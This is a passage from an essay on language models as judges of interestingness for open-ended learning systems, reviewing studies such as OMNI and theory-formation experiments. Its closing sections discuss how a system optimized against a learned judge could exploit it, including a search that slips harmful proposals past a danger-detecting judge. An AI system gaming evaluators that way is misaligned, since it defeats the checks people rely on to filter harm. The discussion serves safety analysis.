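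The judge did much worse with small variations. Gangloff took 1,467 singled-out theorems and had a language model write dull variants of each, such as special cases and weaker versions. The judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for guessing. This is a worrying weakness, since OMNI relies on a judge to discard small variations. Gangloff thinks that choosing among variants requires comparing them with each other, which is closer to what OMNI does when it tells the model which tasks the agent has mastered.

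In *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), 63 people with college-level mathematics experience and twelve language models rated problems from American school competitions for interest and difficulty on a scale of 0 to 100. The models' average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. Ratings from one half of the people explained 72% of the variation in ratings from the other half, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. However, there were only 18 problems, and raters were unlikely to disagree about at least one of them, "What is 28 + 13?"

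The averages also hide some differences between people and models. People's ratings of the same problem varied much more than most models' did, although a pool of four models reproduced the human spread well. Difficulty explained 47% of the variation in interest for a typical person, but 90% or more for the models that reason at length before answering. These models may be rating problems largely by how hard they look. A generator trained to maximize their ratings could drift toward needless complication, as happened in the self-play systems that rewarded the problem writer for difficulty.

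Mishra and colleagues also had models write new competition problems. After the researchers removed the invalid ones, people rated the rest moderately interesting, at around 60 on average. But no model could reliably predict which ones people would prefer. The best had a correlation of 0.336 with human ratings, which explains about 11% of the variation and could have been chance. Models that agreed more with people about human-written problems were no better at judging model-written ones. The comparison was small, but it matters here because a system that searches for interesting problems has to judge problems that machines have written.

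### Learning a measure from a textbook

A language model can also help write a formula for interest, which researchers then test against human choices. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a program that starts from a few basic concepts, combines them into new definitions and conjectures, and tries to prove the conjectures. A short piece of code scores how interesting each concept is, and the scores determine what the program develops next. The researchers judged each version of this code by how many of 180 items from a number theory textbook the program rediscovered in a minute.

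Starting from basic arithmetic, the program found an average of 4.4 items when it chose at random, 5.1 when it preferred novel concepts, and 8.6 when it preferred concepts that take few steps to build. It averaged 6.5 with scoring functions that GPT-4o wrote without feedback. A smaller model then revised the functions over many rounds, and the search kept those that helped the program rediscover more of the textbook. With the best of these, the program averaged between 22 and 24.

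Novelty was barely better than chance at predicting which mathematics people have kept, and a language model's first guess was worse than a simple preference for short constructions. Most of the improvement came from repeatedly checking the codes against human choices, but this method gives no credit to valuable concepts that aren't in the textbook. Even the best codes overrated the concept of equality, which was useful early on but later led the program to produce redundant or empty statements.

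### Whether human interests suit a machine

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalize. A language model predicts what a human would want to learn next, but a machine with a different architecture and different knowledge may learn more from something else. They add that current models can't examine their own state to determine what they are close to learning. It is also unclear whether a model trained on human writing could tell a promising direction from a dead end in areas that people haven't explored.

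An experiment by Zhang and colleagues illustrates the first problem. They added tasks to Crafter that differed from existing ones only by a synonym, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The language model classified these as boring, as most people would. But the agent knew no English and had to learn each phrase from scratch, so practicing them would have taught it something. OMNI's agent learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 learned using learning progress alone, while an agent guided by a judge that the researchers designed by hand learned 389.

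When the researchers told the language model that the agent didn't understand synonyms, the total rose to 393. So a judge can account for a learner unlike itself if someone describes the difference. The problem was easy to notice because the researchers could compare the model with a nearly ideal judge, but they acknowledge that building such a judge won't always be feasible in more complex settings.

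OMNI avoids the second problem by measuring the agent's progress instead of using the language model's estimate of it. That requires testing the agent on every task, which is impossible when there are unlimited tasks. OMNI-EPIC therefore relies on the model to infer from past successes and failures what the robot could learn next. This worked in short runs, but a model choosing its own training material would have to make the same inference about itself.

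Faldor and colleagues suggest that a model could go well beyond human data, into unexplored areas, if it kept reading about the system's growing collection of discoveries. They also searched online for the environments their system had created and didn't find them. Gangloff's results on recent papers are mildly encouraging too, although people work within established traditions even when they write something new. The results of Mishra and colleagues are discouraging, because the models' judgment got worse when the problems came from a machine.

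### What happens when a system optimizes for the judge's approval

A learned judge is still a proxy for what is interesting, and most of these experiments optimized only weakly for its approval. OMNI's judge sorted a fixed list of tasks. In OMNI-EPIC, the model that proposed tasks wasn't trained on the judge's verdicts. Kumar and colleagues did optimize directly for CLIP's scores, but mostly in simulations that could produce only a limited range of pictures. None of these studies shows what a system would produce if it were trained for a long time to satisfy a judge of what is interesting.

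Zhang and colleagues predict that any model used to judge what is interesting will turn out to have flaws once it becomes the optimization target, and that training a task generator on the judge's approval might eventually make that approval meaningless. The closest precedent is the image classifier that labeled evolved yellow and black stripes a school bus, since it too had learned from human examples.

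Even without any deliberate exploitation, a weak judge gives disappointing results when a system selects hard. Suppose that human and model ratings both follow a bell curve, and a system keeps the model's favorite out of 1,000 candidates. On average, that favorite will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on the model's scale. If the correlation between the two ratings is $r$, its expected position on the human scale is

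$$r \times 3.2$$

For the best agreement on human-written problems, the correlation $r$ is about 0.88, so people would rate the chosen problem about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. For model-written problems, $r$ is 0.336, and they would rate it only 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. That is still better than choosing at random, but the calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same among the most extreme candidates, where this assumption is most likely to fail.

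Zhang and colleagues propose to keep asking people for ratings and to update the judge whenever it starts to go wrong. This is sensible, and developers already train language models to follow human preferences this way. But asking people loses some of the speed that made a learned judge attractive, and it works only while they can still evaluate what the system produces. It also may not always be enough, since retraining the classifier of handwritten digits didn't stop evolution from fooling it.

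### Interesting, worthwhile and harmless

A judge could predict human interest perfectly and still be a poor guide to what a system should make. People are interested in disasters, crimes and weapons, so a model might correctly predict that many chemists would find a new nerve agent fascinating. OMNI's prompts specify tasks that are novel, diverse and "at least worth learning", which brings in some notion of worth, but they don't include any criterion about whether a task could hurt anyone. That omission is harmless in a simulated kitchen, where the tasks can't hurt anyone.

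Useful things can also look dull at first. Gangloff found that the language model scored 54.9%, little better than chance, at recognizing which new definitions contributors would list as important. The amount of later use was a better indicator, at 67.7%. A definition is valuable mainly because of the theorems it makes possible, and these may not exist yet when someone proposes it. The model was only slightly better, at 59.1%, at predicting which of a paper's results later authors would cite.

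A designer could have language models judge separately how interesting, useful and dangerous a proposal is, and reject any proposal that carries a serious risk of harm, whatever its other scores. The search would then put the same pressure on the danger judge as on the others, because it could score well by finding interesting proposals whose harm the judge misses.
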